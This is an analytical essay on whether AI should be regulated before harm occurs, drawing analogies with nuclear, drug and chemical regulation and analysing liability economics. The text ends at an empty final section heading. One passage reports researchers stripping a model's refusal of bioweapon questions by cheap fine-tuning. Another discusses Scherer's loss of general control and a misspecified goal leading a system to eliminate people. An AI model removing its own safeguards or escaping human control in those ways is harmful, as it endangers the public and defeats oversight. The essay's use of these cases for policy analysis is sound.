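# The Case for Regulating AI Before Harm Occurs, by Analogy with Other Public Risks

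## The argument and its terms

The case for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) before harm occurs rests on a comparison with older dangers. Most industrial countries control pollution, toxic chemicals, medicines, steam boilers and nuclear reactors through rules that apply in advance. A company must run tests, meet a standard or get permission first, even if it has never hurt anyone. Many lawyers, researchers and legislators think governments should treat AI the same way, and some of them want regulators to step in while a company is still building its most capable systems. Opponents reply that AI is too unlike a boiler or a drug for the comparison to hold, or that such early rules will cost more than they save. Other critics think risk management is too lenient on companies.

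### Before the harm and after it

Legal writers sort safety rules by when they take effect. *Ex ante regulation* applies before harm occurs, and includes required tests, standards and licences. *Ex post liability* is the duty to compensate people who have been harmed, which courts enforce after the harm occurs. A restaurant faces both. The city inspects the kitchen before the restaurant opens and can refuse a permit, and a court can later award damages to a diner who falls ill from bad oysters.

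The threat of a lawsuit also prevents harm in advance, since a cook who fears one throws the old oysters out. Economists therefore treat liability and regulation as different means to the same end. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between them depends on four things: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the danger, whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that neither is better in general and that using both usually serves society best. Defenders of ex ante rules on AI therefore need not oppose lawsuits, but they do have to show that lawsuits alone would leave too much danger in place.

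*Risk regulation* means public rules that seek to assess and reduce the chance and size of harm across a whole population. A court hearing the oyster case decides who should pay one diner, whereas a risk regulator works out how many diners fall ill each year and how to reduce that number. The legal scholar Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, sorts the tools into three groups. The first is precautionary measures, including bans and licences, which are approvals that an authority must give before an activity can begin. The second is risk analysis and mitigation, which usually falls to the developer. The third applies once a product is in use, and includes monitoring and licences that the authority can revoke. Her examples include the Delaney Clause of 1958, in which the US Congress in effect set zero tolerance for food additives that research had shown might cause cancer, and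 the licensing of medicines, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers evidence of safety and efficacy before it approves a drug.

Risk regulation therefore overlaps with ex ante regulation but is not identical to it. An official who removes a product from sale after the first injuries is still regulating risk, because the purpose is to prevent further injuries.

### Development, deployment and release

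"Before harm" covers a long period, and much of the disagreement about AI is over when in that period the rules should start. *Development* is designing, training and testing an AI model before anyone uses it for real work. *Deployment* is putting the model to use, either for the public or inside the company that made it. The second case is called *internal deployment*, and an example is the company's own programmers writing code with the model before customers have access. *Release* is making the model available outside the company. Similarly, a van maker develops a van when its engineers design and crash-test it, deploys it internally when its own staff drive it between factories, and releases it when dealers start to sell it.

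The word "deployment" is used in different senses, which can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the ordinary sense of putting an AI system into operational use in real-world settings, and defines release separately. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, uses "deploy" more narrowly to mean making a model available to a third party, which the report would call release. The law covers internal use separately, by requiring the largest developers to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks from it and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments. A demand for tests "before deployment" is therefore stricter in the ordinary sense than in the Californian one, because the company's own staff must also wait to use the system.

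Much of the debate concerns *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. This definition shifts as the technology advances, which makes it awkward to write into law. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a group with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no numerical threshold. It also includes specialised models, as well as agents and robots that run on frontier models. California's law instead covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in later rounds of training.

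That count is the model's *training compute*. It is an indirect measure of danger, but it can be estimated before training begins. A developer learns what the model can do by testing it afterwards. The legislators seem to have had this difference in mind when they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year from 2027, and to consider whether a developer could know in advance that the law would apply and whether outsiders could check.

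An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds. Bengio and colleagues explain that "open source" is a more demanding label because it also involves things like the source code and training data, though people still disagree about which of these a developer must share. The weights matter most to a regulator because the developer cannot recall them once strangers have copies. A rule meant to prevent harm from an open-weight model therefore has to work before release or apply to the people who downloaded it.

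### Where the comparison came from

Scherer (2016), an American attorney, made an early version of the comparison in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The public was already alarmed about AI, and in 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk had suggested that it might need national or international oversight. But apart from a few states' rules on driverless cars and drones, there was almost no legislation, and little legal scholarship to guide any. Scherer borrowed the term "public risk" from the legal writer Peter Huber, who used it in 1985 for threats to health or safety that are mass-produced, widely spread and largely outside the understanding and control of those who bear them. Early writers on public risk had mostly meant nuclear technology, environmental threats and mass-produced goods, and Scherer added AI to these.

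He asked which branch of government could best handle a risk of this kind. He observed that courts have to wait for somebody to sue, which generally happens after the damage. They also see one accident at a time, so a judge learns little about what a technology does in general. Legislatures and specialist agencies can act before the damage occurs. He wanted legislators to set the goals, an agency of experts to write the detailed rules, and courts to decide who was responsible when something went wrong.

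The scheme Scherer built on this analysis was milder than the comparison might suggest. An agency would test AI systems and certify the safe ones, but could not ban the rest. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence in court, while the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would each be liable for the full damages without any proof of fault. In the abstract, Scherer called this an "indirect form of AI regulation". He stopped there because he thought the ways people develop AI would make direct control in advance difficult. But if AI truly posed a catastrophic risk, he wrote, something as rigorous as the American system of drug approval might be necessary.

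By 2023, lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic were converging on risk regulation, according to Kaminski. Her evidence came from five texts: the European Union's data protection law, the draft of its AI Act, a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a bill in Congress and another in Washington State. Only the data protection law was then both binding and in effect, but all five shared a method of identifying the harms that an AI system might do and reducing them, usually before they occurred.

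Scholars had been moving the same way. Andrew Tutt had called for a licensing agency modeled on the FDA, Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale for something close to licensing, and Andrew Selbst for assessments of a system's likely effects. Kaminski found that such writers argued that lawsuits are poorly suited to systems whose workings are hard to see into, and that some harms stay hidden for a time or involve trade-offs that a whole society should make. They also argued that rules applied in advance can change a system's design for everyone it affects, without waiting for individuals to assert their rights. Kaminski counted herself among the advocates and said their arguments were often convincing, but she wrote the article largely to show what the approach misses.

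### The five premises

Neither Scherer nor Kaminski lays the argument out step by step. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. AI creates public risks.
2. Liability after the harm does not control those risks well enough.
3. Societies have controlled comparable risks beforehand, with tolerable success.
4. AI resembles those risks in what made prior control work: people can assess the danger, and regulators can find and reach those who create it.
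5. The gains from acting early exceed the costs.

The conclusion is that governments should regulate AI before it does harm, and should regulate the most dangerous development before deployment.

Premises 1 and 2 together establish a need. Someone who agrees that AI endangers the public but thinks the fear of lawsuits will keep developers careful can reject premise 2, and with it the conclusion.

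Premise 3 is a claim about history, and a historian who knew nothing about AI could judge it. The word "tolerable" allows for the harmful drugs that regulators have approved and the reactors they licensed that later failed. The premise requires only that people have fared acceptably under prior control, and better than they would have without it. Premise 4 connects that history to AI. It has two parts, and either could be true without the other. A regulator might know which companies are training frontier models but have no reliable way to tell which models are dangerous. Or the tests might be excellent, but the dangerous work might go on where no inspector thinks to look.

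Premise 5 concerns a choice that officials have to make with little evidence. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". An official who acts early may impose useless or unnecessary rules, and one who waits may leave people unprotected from serious harm. One answer is *precaution*, which means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. People who favour precaution will accept premise 5 on weaker evidence than others will, so two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about premise 5.

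Many people accept the first half of the conclusion but doubt the second. A law that requires certain tests before a model goes on sale would satisfy the first half. The second half, regulating development, relies much more heavily on premise 4, because the regulator must find a model that nobody outside the company has seen and judge its dangers while it is unfinished.

The conclusion also does not require treating every risk the same way. The group at the World Internet Conference recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It prioritizes quick response and containment for harms that occur often and spread fast.

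### How an argument from analogy works

Premises 3 and 4 form an argument from analogy. In such an argument, we start from a case where something is known to have worked and infer that it will work in a new case because the two cases share certain features. The inference holds only to the extent that those features caused the original success. Suppose a gardener's tomatoes did well against a south-facing wall, and she expects peppers to do well there next year. Tomatoes and peppers are both red, and both grow well in warmth. If the wall's warmth made the tomatoes thrive, her inference is a good one, but the shared colour doesn't strengthen it, and neither would any number of other irrelevant resemblances.

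The same test applies to differences. AI is software and a boiler is iron, but that difference weakens the argument only if something about the iron helped inspectors prevent explosions.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such works object that the two fields differ too much, because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and changes fast and unpredictably. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness. People can use it to find precise concepts, avoid policies that failed, or take an ambitious proposal seriously. Even finding that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI is useful.

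But her answer is of limited help here, because she adds that transferring a policy directly does require close similarity. Anyone who wants governments to license AI models because they license reactors is proposing such a transfer, and so needs premise 4 to be true.

An analogy between AI and other public risks can easily rest on the wrong kind of similarity. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, restates the case with medicines and aviation as precedents. The drug thalidomide left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, and flying became much safer as governments tightened the rules. The paper acknowledges that the harms in those fields are physical while those of AI are "systemic", but argues that the reason for regulating is the same, above all to prevent irreparable damage before it spreads. That may well be right,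 but a shared reason to want control in advance doesn't show that such control would succeed. Success depends on what the regulators of drugs and aircraft were able to do, and on whether a regulator of AI could do something equivalent.

Scherer argued that the older risks were controllable because the activities behind them were expensive and visible. Nuclear plants, chemical works and factories for consumer goods all needed heavy investment, so outside government only large corporations could create most public risks. The plants stood in plain view, and the people who ran them usually had to be on site, so regulators had little trouble working out what he called the "who" and "where" of a danger. On this account, the comparable facts for AI would be what it takes to train a frontier model and who can afford to do it.

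## Whether AI is a public risk

The first premise is that AI creates public risks. Whether this is true depends partly on how strictly one reads Huber's definition of a public risk. Under that definition, the danger must threaten health or safety, come from a central source or mass production, reach many people, and be largely outside their understanding and control.

In *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, a paper for a 1985 symposium, Huber gave examples of public risks: large power plants, jumbo jets, mass-produced vaccines, chemical additives in food, hazardous waste and recombinant DNA. He contrasted these with private risks, such as wood stoves and car journeys, which arise in many separate places and are more or less controlled by the people who run them. Public risks, he wrote, generally combine a very small number with a very large one. Pollution reaches nearly everyone but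 is unlikely to harm any particular person, while a reactor will probably never expose anybody but could do widespread harm if it did.

The line between public and private risks is blurred. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (Gillette and Krier, 1990), a long critique of Huber, gives the example of pollution from thousands of cars or wood stoves. Each source is small and private, but everyone breathes the pollution. Huber himself had conceded that risks lie along a continuum.

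### What Huber used the term for

Those who want to regulate AI in advance have taken the term "public risk" from Huber, who thought society was already too hard on new technology. His 1985 article in the *Columbia Law Review* warned against letting courts manage public risks. In a lawsuit over a vaccine, the court sees the injured child but not the children whom the vaccine saved from whooping cough. The manufacturer can speak for those children, but Huber thought it a poor spokesman because it would claim such benefits whether or not they existed. He wanted courts to defer to expert agencies, which can compare a product with what people would use instead.

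Huber also argued that hostility to new risks can preserve older and larger ones. As Gillette and Krier summarise the article, he believed that newer technologies are generally safer than older ones, and public risks generally safer than private ones. If judges and juries impose special costs on a new technology, people will stay with the old one. Public risk then falls while, in his words, "our aggregate consumption of risk begins to increase". His favourite example was nuclear power, which he considered much safer than burning coal.

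The same could be true of AI. If driverless cars killed fewer people than the human drivers they replaced, a rule that kept them off the road would lead to more deaths. So AI could meet every part of Huber's definition without making life more dangerous on balance.

Huber also thought agencies could do harm. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, distinguished agencies that set standards for existing hazards from those that screen new products before anyone may sell them. A standard-setting agency has to produce evidence of harm, whereas a screening agency can refuse a product merely because the applicant has not proved it safe. Huber thought this bias towards familiar products was slowing progress and often making people less safe. He can therefore be cited in favour of expert regulators over courts, but hardly in favour of licensing. Gillette and Krier doubted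 even the case for regulators, concluding that agencies might fall far short of what their admirers promised and that nobody had justified handing them the courts' work wholesale.

The term is still useful because it identifies dangers that buyers and sellers are unlikely to resolve themselves. If customers know that a ladder is flimsy, they buy another brand. Gillette and Krier explain that this correction is weak for public risks because the harm often appears years later, each person's share may be small, and the chance of disaster may be too low for anyone to think about. They imagine a manager with money for only one of two projects. One is almost certain to raise profits by $1 million, and the other removes a 1% chance of losing $100 million. On average the two are worth the same. But the manager will lean towards the profit, because she can show it to her superiors and she cannot show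 them an accident that never happened. A manager at an AI company choosing between a new feature and a new safeguard is in much the same position.

### Four cases

The term "AI" covers too many things for a single answer to whether it is a public risk. The table applies the definition to four of them: a program that ranks job applicants, a chatbot that a user chooses to talk to, an open-weight model that strangers have altered, and AI-assisted hacking of people who never used AI.

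| Case | Threat to health or safety | Centrally or mass-produced | Broadly distributed | Outside the bearer's understanding and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring algorithm | Indirect at most | Yes, if a vendor sells it widely | Yes, if many employers use it | Yes |
| Chatbot | In some uses | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Altered open-weight model | Yes, if it helps with weapons or attacks | The original, but not the alteration | Yes | Yes |
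| AI-assisted hacking | When it disrupts essential services | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hiring algorithm is among the systems that the California State Assembly's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes as relatively simple tools for a narrow purpose. These tools make predictions from historical data, so they can repeat its biases. If one vendor sells the same program to hundreds of employers, they may all reject an applicant whom it wrongly marks down. She didn't choose the program, cannot correct it, and may never learn why she was rejected.

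She loses a job offer, though, while Huber wrote about threats to health or safety. He partly connected the two when he remarked that steady work in almost any industry is much safer than the poverty of unemployment. But a biased program mostly changes who gets the job, not how many people have one, so it may shift the danger to health from one group to another without changing the total. That can be a serious injustice, and Gillette and Krier note that a risk regulator should care about who bears a risk as well as how large it is. Still, calling this bias a public risk requires a broader definition than Huber's.

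Lack of user control is the condition a chatbot may not meet, since the user opened the program and can close it. But Huber counted air travel as a public risk even though passengers choose to fly, because they cannot inspect the engines or take over from the pilot. How closely a chatbot resembles an aircraft depends on what the user asks. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may be unable to judge the answer, and an error could injure her. Medical advice from a widely used chatbot therefore fits the definition about as well as air travel does. Suggesting a title for a poem doesn't fit it at all, because the user can judge the title for herself.

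Open-weight models are harder to classify. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin describe a 2023 experiment in which MIT researchers worked with a model from Meta. When asked how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus to release it, the model refused, as Meta had intended. The researchers then spent about $200 on fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, to remove the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions aren't the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but removing the safeguards cost a tiny fraction of the estimated $5 million spent on training the original model.

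The description "centrally produced" only partly fits AI. A single company created the model's abilities at great expense, so in that respect the danger has a central source. But the version that gives dangerous answers may come from anyone with a few hundred dollars to alter the model, which makes it more like the cottage-industry products that Huber classed as private risks. The people it endangers are still spread as widely as the victims of a chemical leak, and have no more control over the risk. Gillette and Krier's example of car pollution is a close parallel. Thousands of separate drivers produce the smog, but each car comes from a factory, where a regulator can set an emission standard. The standard does less good if owners can easily remove the equipment that meets it. Finding the people who alter a model is a separate problem for regulators, and it affects premise 4 more than premise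 1.

AI-assisted hacking comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers combined software that security teams had designed to test their own defences with either cheap, capable open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. These tools are mass-produced, and one person can use them against many targets.

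Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counted 830 reported incidents of unauthorised access in the first half of October 2026, against 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October. From April to mid-October, the incidents exposed data on a cumulative 260 million people, roughly twice Japan's population, because the total counts many people more than once. The companies that reported possible leaks in late October included an airline, a life insurer and a restaurant chain. Their customers could not have secured the companies' computers, and many of them may never have used AI.

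The commission's figures cover every kind of unauthorised access, with or without AI, and leave out financial and telecommunications firms. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as AI-powered, but we can't tell from that what share of the increase AI caused. Stolen customer records also threaten privacy and money more directly than safety. An attack becomes physically dangerous when it disables something like a hospital. One of the Japanese institutions reporting a possible leak was a university hospital, but the report concerned data, not the treatment of patients.

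A technology can add to a danger without changing its nature, so AI can be a public risk even if this is simply the old risk of hacking. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would have lacked. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point three weeks earlier, but warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If burglars could suddenly try every door in a city with the effort of trying one, householders would be in more danger, even though their locks were no weaker than before.

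Horne also said that AI was helping defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Huber accused courts of neglecting this kind of benefit. AI may make computers safer in the end, but the people whose data leaked in October were still exposed, so a public risk exists despite the repairs. The repairs are relevant to how much regulation is worthwhile.

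### What AI adds to older public risks

Scherer thought AI differed from earlier public risks because it can act in ways its makers did not foresee. One of his examples was C-Path, a program that learned to predict the course of breast cancer from images of tissue. Pathologists had expected the tumour cells to be most informative, but C-Path found that the supporting tissue around them was a better predictor. Scherer's explanation was that a person short of time settles for a solution that is good enough, while a program can search through far more possibilities, including ones that experts would have dismissed.

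Designers often intend an AI system to behave unexpectedly because they want it to find answers that people would have missed, even if they would never have chosen a particular unexpected act. If the system keeps learning after release, its behaviour also depends partly on experiences that they can neither control nor predict.

Older products such as thalidomide also surprised their makers, but general-purpose AI can surprise its developers in a wider range of ways. Scherer observed in 2016 that a chess program might play an astonishing move but would still only be playing chess, and he expected more versatile systems to surprise people more. Arbel and colleagues give later examples in which the ability itself was unexpected. Developers trained language models to work with text, and users then discovered that the models could play chess well or read badly scrambled words. A developer testing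 a general-purpose model has a less definite idea of where to look for problems than a drug company, which at least knows that side effects will occur in a body.

Control is the other difference. Scherer separates two ways of losing it:

- A *loss of local control* occurs when the people legally responsible for operating and supervising an AI system can no longer control it.
- A *loss of general control* occurs when no human being can.

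If a thief hijacks a company's delivery robot, the company has lost local control, but there is still a person whom the police could arrest or persuade to stop. If general control is lost, there is no such person. Scherer lists several possible causes of either kind of loss, including damaged equipment, a security breach, the speed of computers and flawed programming. He is most interested in flawed programming, because designers might cause the loss through a deliberate choice whose consequences they misjudged.

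He adds that a loss of general control need not hurt anyone, so long as the system's objectives match the public's. He doubts that designers could easily ensure this, because people can hardly define their own values precisely. He quotes an example from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which programmers tell a system to minimise human suffering. People will always find some way to suffer, so the system's best course is to eliminate them. It would do so without malice, because its programming gives no weight to what the programmers meant.

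Operators can also lose control of a nuclear reactor for a time. But a damaged reactor doesn't learn, and Scherer warned that control of an AI system may be hard to regain if its designers built it to learn and adapt. He concluded that AI could create public risks on a far larger scale than human behaviour alone does.

That conclusion rests on reasoning about systems more capable than any that existed when he wrote, and people can reject it without rejecting premise 1. None of the four cases involves a loss of general control, and in the hacking cases the attacker is in control. If general control were ever lost, though, the last of Huber's conditions would apply to everybody, including the developer.

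### The technology or its uses

Some writers accept that people do harm with AI but deny that the risk comes from AI itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that transformed society but remained tools. They argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. The same persuasive email could advertise a shop or trick a pensioner into giving up her password, and a model asked to write it cannot distinguish the two uses. They would therefore place most defences against misuse further downstream, for instance in the filters that catch fraudulent email.

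If they are right, premise 1 should say that certain uses of AI create public risks, and the rules should apply mainly to hospitals, employers, banks and others who use AI. The hiring algorithm supports their view, because a law against discrimination in hiring can bind the employer whatever software it uses, and nobody needs to examine a frontier model to enforce it. The NCSC's findings also partly support it. If attackers are exploiting only familiar weaknesses, organisations can protect themselves by taking the familiar precautions they have neglected.

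Arbel and colleagues had already argued the opposite. They accept that governments should regulate particular applications, but they also want "systemic" regulation, meaning rules on AI as a technology, including its research and development. They point to features that AI systems share across uses. Models acquire abilities that nobody programmed, their internal workings are opaque even to experts, anyone can copy them cheaply and quickly, and they increasingly pursue goals on their own. Rules on hiring or banking would also leave unsolved the underlying alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making AI systems pursue their goals while respecting human values.

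Kaminski and others had studied advance regulation of particular AI systems, but Arbel and colleagues found few legal scholars who addressed the technology as a whole. One exception was Kolt (2024), who writes of "algorithmic black swans", extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He means society-wide harm from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI, comparable to the 2008 financial crisis, which spread through an entire economy. A regulator who looked only at how one bank or hospital used a system could miss this danger, because it would come from many organisations relying on unsafe systems at the same time.

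The argument about unforeseen abilities seems the hardest for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer. People can only write rules for uses they have thought of, and the developers of a general-purpose model may not know what it can do until others have tried it. Downstream defences also protect people unevenly, since a bank can hire a security team but its customers have to rely on the bank to do so. However, the email example shows that no control on the model itself will stop all misuse, so rules on development could not replace downstream defences.

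Their own comparison with electricity suggests that the choice is less stark than either side makes it sound. Governments have safety rules for power stations and wiring, and separate ones for toasters. The case for regulating AI during development depends on the model itself being dangerous, as a power station is, however people later use it. That case gets little support from a biased hiring program, and considerably more from a model that can help a stranger attack a hospital or that has abilities its developer has not yet discovered.

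## Why liability after the harm may not be enough

Premise 2 is that the fear of lawsuits does not make AI developers careful enough. One way to test this is to apply Shavell's four considerations: knowledge of the danger, ability to pay, the chance of being held liable, and administrative costs.

### What the threat of a lawsuit is worth

Suppose that a precaution costs *x* and removes a probability *p* of an accident that would cause a loss *L*. Society gains from the precaution if *x* is less than *pL*, the loss it prevents on average. The developer does a different sum. Let *q* be the chance that a court would hold it liable after the accident, and *W* the value of everything it owns. It can never pay more than *W*, so a developer that cares only about money will buy the precaution only if

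*x* < *p* × *q* × min(*L*, *W*),

where min(*L*, *W*) is the smaller of the two. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the working paper behind his 1984 model, used the same expression for what an injurer expects to pay.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and it could remove the danger for $500 million. The precaution would save society $1 billion on average, twice what it costs. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution would save the developer only $100 million on average. It would therefore not spend the $500 million, even if the victims were certain to sue and win.

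The table shows how the decision changes with the developer's assets and its chance of being held liable.

| Developer's assets (*W*) | Chance of being held liable (*q*) | Developer's expected saving | Does it buy the $500 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | $100 million | No |
| $60 billion | 100% | $600 million | Yes |
| $60 billion | 80% | $480 million | No |
| $100 billion | 100% | $1 billion | Yes |
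| $100 billion | 40% | $400 million | No |

Liability works much better for smaller accidents. If the loss were $5 billion, even the developer worth $10 billion would have to bear all of it, and if it were certain to be sued, it would pay for every precaution society wanted. But it has no financial reason to reduce the part of a loss above $10 billion. For example, a measure that cut the loss from $100 billion to $20 billion would save the developer nothing, even though other people would lose $80 billion less.

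### Who knows more about the danger

The strongest argument for liability is that each company can use what it knows about its own risk. A regulator who cannot tell how dangerous each company is has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's model, the best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones spend too little.

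AI developers generally know more about their models than any agency does. Building on this point, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that regulators can make companies adopt established safety practices but are poor at making them look for new ones. New practices are needed because nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably safe at every level of capability, and a developer that expects to pay for whatever harm it causes has a reason to look for them.

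This argument requires *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the more common rule of *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, so following established practice is usually enough to avoid liability. Shavell (2008) adds in *Liability for Accidents* that because a careful company isn't liable under negligence, it ignores the remaining danger when deciding how much of a risky activity to undertake. Courts look mainly at the care a company took, and he says they would struggle to include some other things in the standard, such as research and development.

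American law reserves strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where people must pay for injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions.

But a developer that knows more than the regulator may still be unaware that its model has a dangerous ability, or may underestimate the dangers it does know about. The *p* in its calculation is its own estimate, so if the developer in the example believes the chance of disaster is 0.1% when it is really 1%, it expects to save only $100 million, even with unlimited assets and certain liability. Shavell extended his model to cover a risk that the regulator understands and the companies underestimate, and found that regulation could then correct their mistake. Whether AI regulators would estimate the risk any better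 is a question for premise 4.

### Whether the developer could pay

A company that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes is *judgment-proof*. Such a company takes too little care and engages in too many risky activities, because other people bear part of the loss.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tested whether frontier AI developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. Trout thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many of the startups plausibly could not, because they were losing money and their assets were mostly staff and ideas, which creditors can't easily sell. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, if the investors weren't scared off. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had argued earlier that the industry's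 principal problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that developers couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. To his surprise, he now concluded that it wasn't. His figures date from mid-2025, and he expected the startups to end up either very judgment-proof or not at all.

However, Trout chose the $20 billion figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not because it estimates what an AI catastrophe would cost. A company with $300 billion could also pay for the $100 billion accident in the example. But if the loss were $1 trillion, it could pay less than a third, and Weil points out that the disaster might leave no working court to collect even that. Trout's finding is good evidence that the richest developers could pay for very large accidents, but not that they could pay for the catastrophes that worry people most.

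Trout believes that competition distorts developers' decisions more than limited assets do. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival. The developer counts those lost sales as part of the cost of the precaution, but the sales that the rival gains are not a loss to society. If the precaution in the example also cost the developer $2 billion in sales, the developer would refuse to take it, even knowing that it would pay for the whole $100 billion loss if the harm occurred. Requiring every competitor to run the same test would remove much of this extra cost.

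Competition can also improve safety. Customers notice a chatbot that often invents facts, so Trout expects developers to work hard on that problem. But customers have much less reason to pay more for a model that is slightly less likely to cause a rare disaster. As evidence that developers neglect the risk of such disasters, he cites news reports of companies that rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey suggests that developers do too little safety work, though competition may not be the reason.

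### Whether a court would hold it liable

Many people are willing to sue AI developers. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also count five private complaints from the same week. By June, Florida had already sued OpenAI, and Character.AI, another chatbot company, had settled claims against it. Courts had also refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

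Many of the private suits concern a single death or injury. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI on October 16, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

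In cases like these, the families know who was harmed and which company to sue. The remaining difficulty is usually proving causation. A court may have to decide whether the woman would have reduced her medicine anyway, or would have done so more safely without the chatbot. These questions are hard, but courts deal with similar ones in claims against doctors.

It is less clear whether a developer must pay when someone uses its model to commit a crime. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT cannot be a defective product because it is not a product, and that the company is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in answer to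 a woman's suit over the shooting, OpenAI also said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts generally accept arguments like these, *q* will be close to zero for much of the harm that criminals do with a model's help. Such misuse is one of the main reasons people give for regulating models before release.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles that software, including AI systems, is a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and courts can order them to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or that it caused the harm, a court can presume either one if the claimant shows it is likely. These rules raise *q* but do not increase *W*. They also cover only certain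 losses, such as death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and they exclude open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. By default, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which may matter a lot for a model with unforeseen abilities.

Several organizations may contribute to one accident. For example, one company trains a model, another alters it, and a hospital relies on the result. The economist Garoupa and a co-author studied accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows what prevention would cost the other. Because care by one party makes both less likely to be liable, each has a reason to leave it to the other, and both take too little care. They found that regulation avoids this problem.

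Some harms are too far removed from a company's decision for a court to hold the company liable. Weil gives the hypothetical example of Meta releasing an open-weight model from which Chinese developers learn enough to catch up with their American rivals. OpenAI then rushes, takes less care, and releases a system that injures people. Meta's decision contributed to the injuries, but Weil says it is implausible that a court would hold Meta liable, and he accepts that some direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

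Courts could in principle correct for a low *q*. If a company escapes liability three times in four, Shavell's remedy is to charge it four times the harm when it is caught. This fails when the company cannot pay that much. The developer in the last row of the table has $100 billion and a 40% chance of being held liable, but it would have to owe $250 billion for the threat to be strong enough.

It is also hard to use the courts before anyone has been hurt. Some AI executives have said that their technology could threaten humanity's existence, but the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that someone could sue to stop them.

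### What each system costs to run

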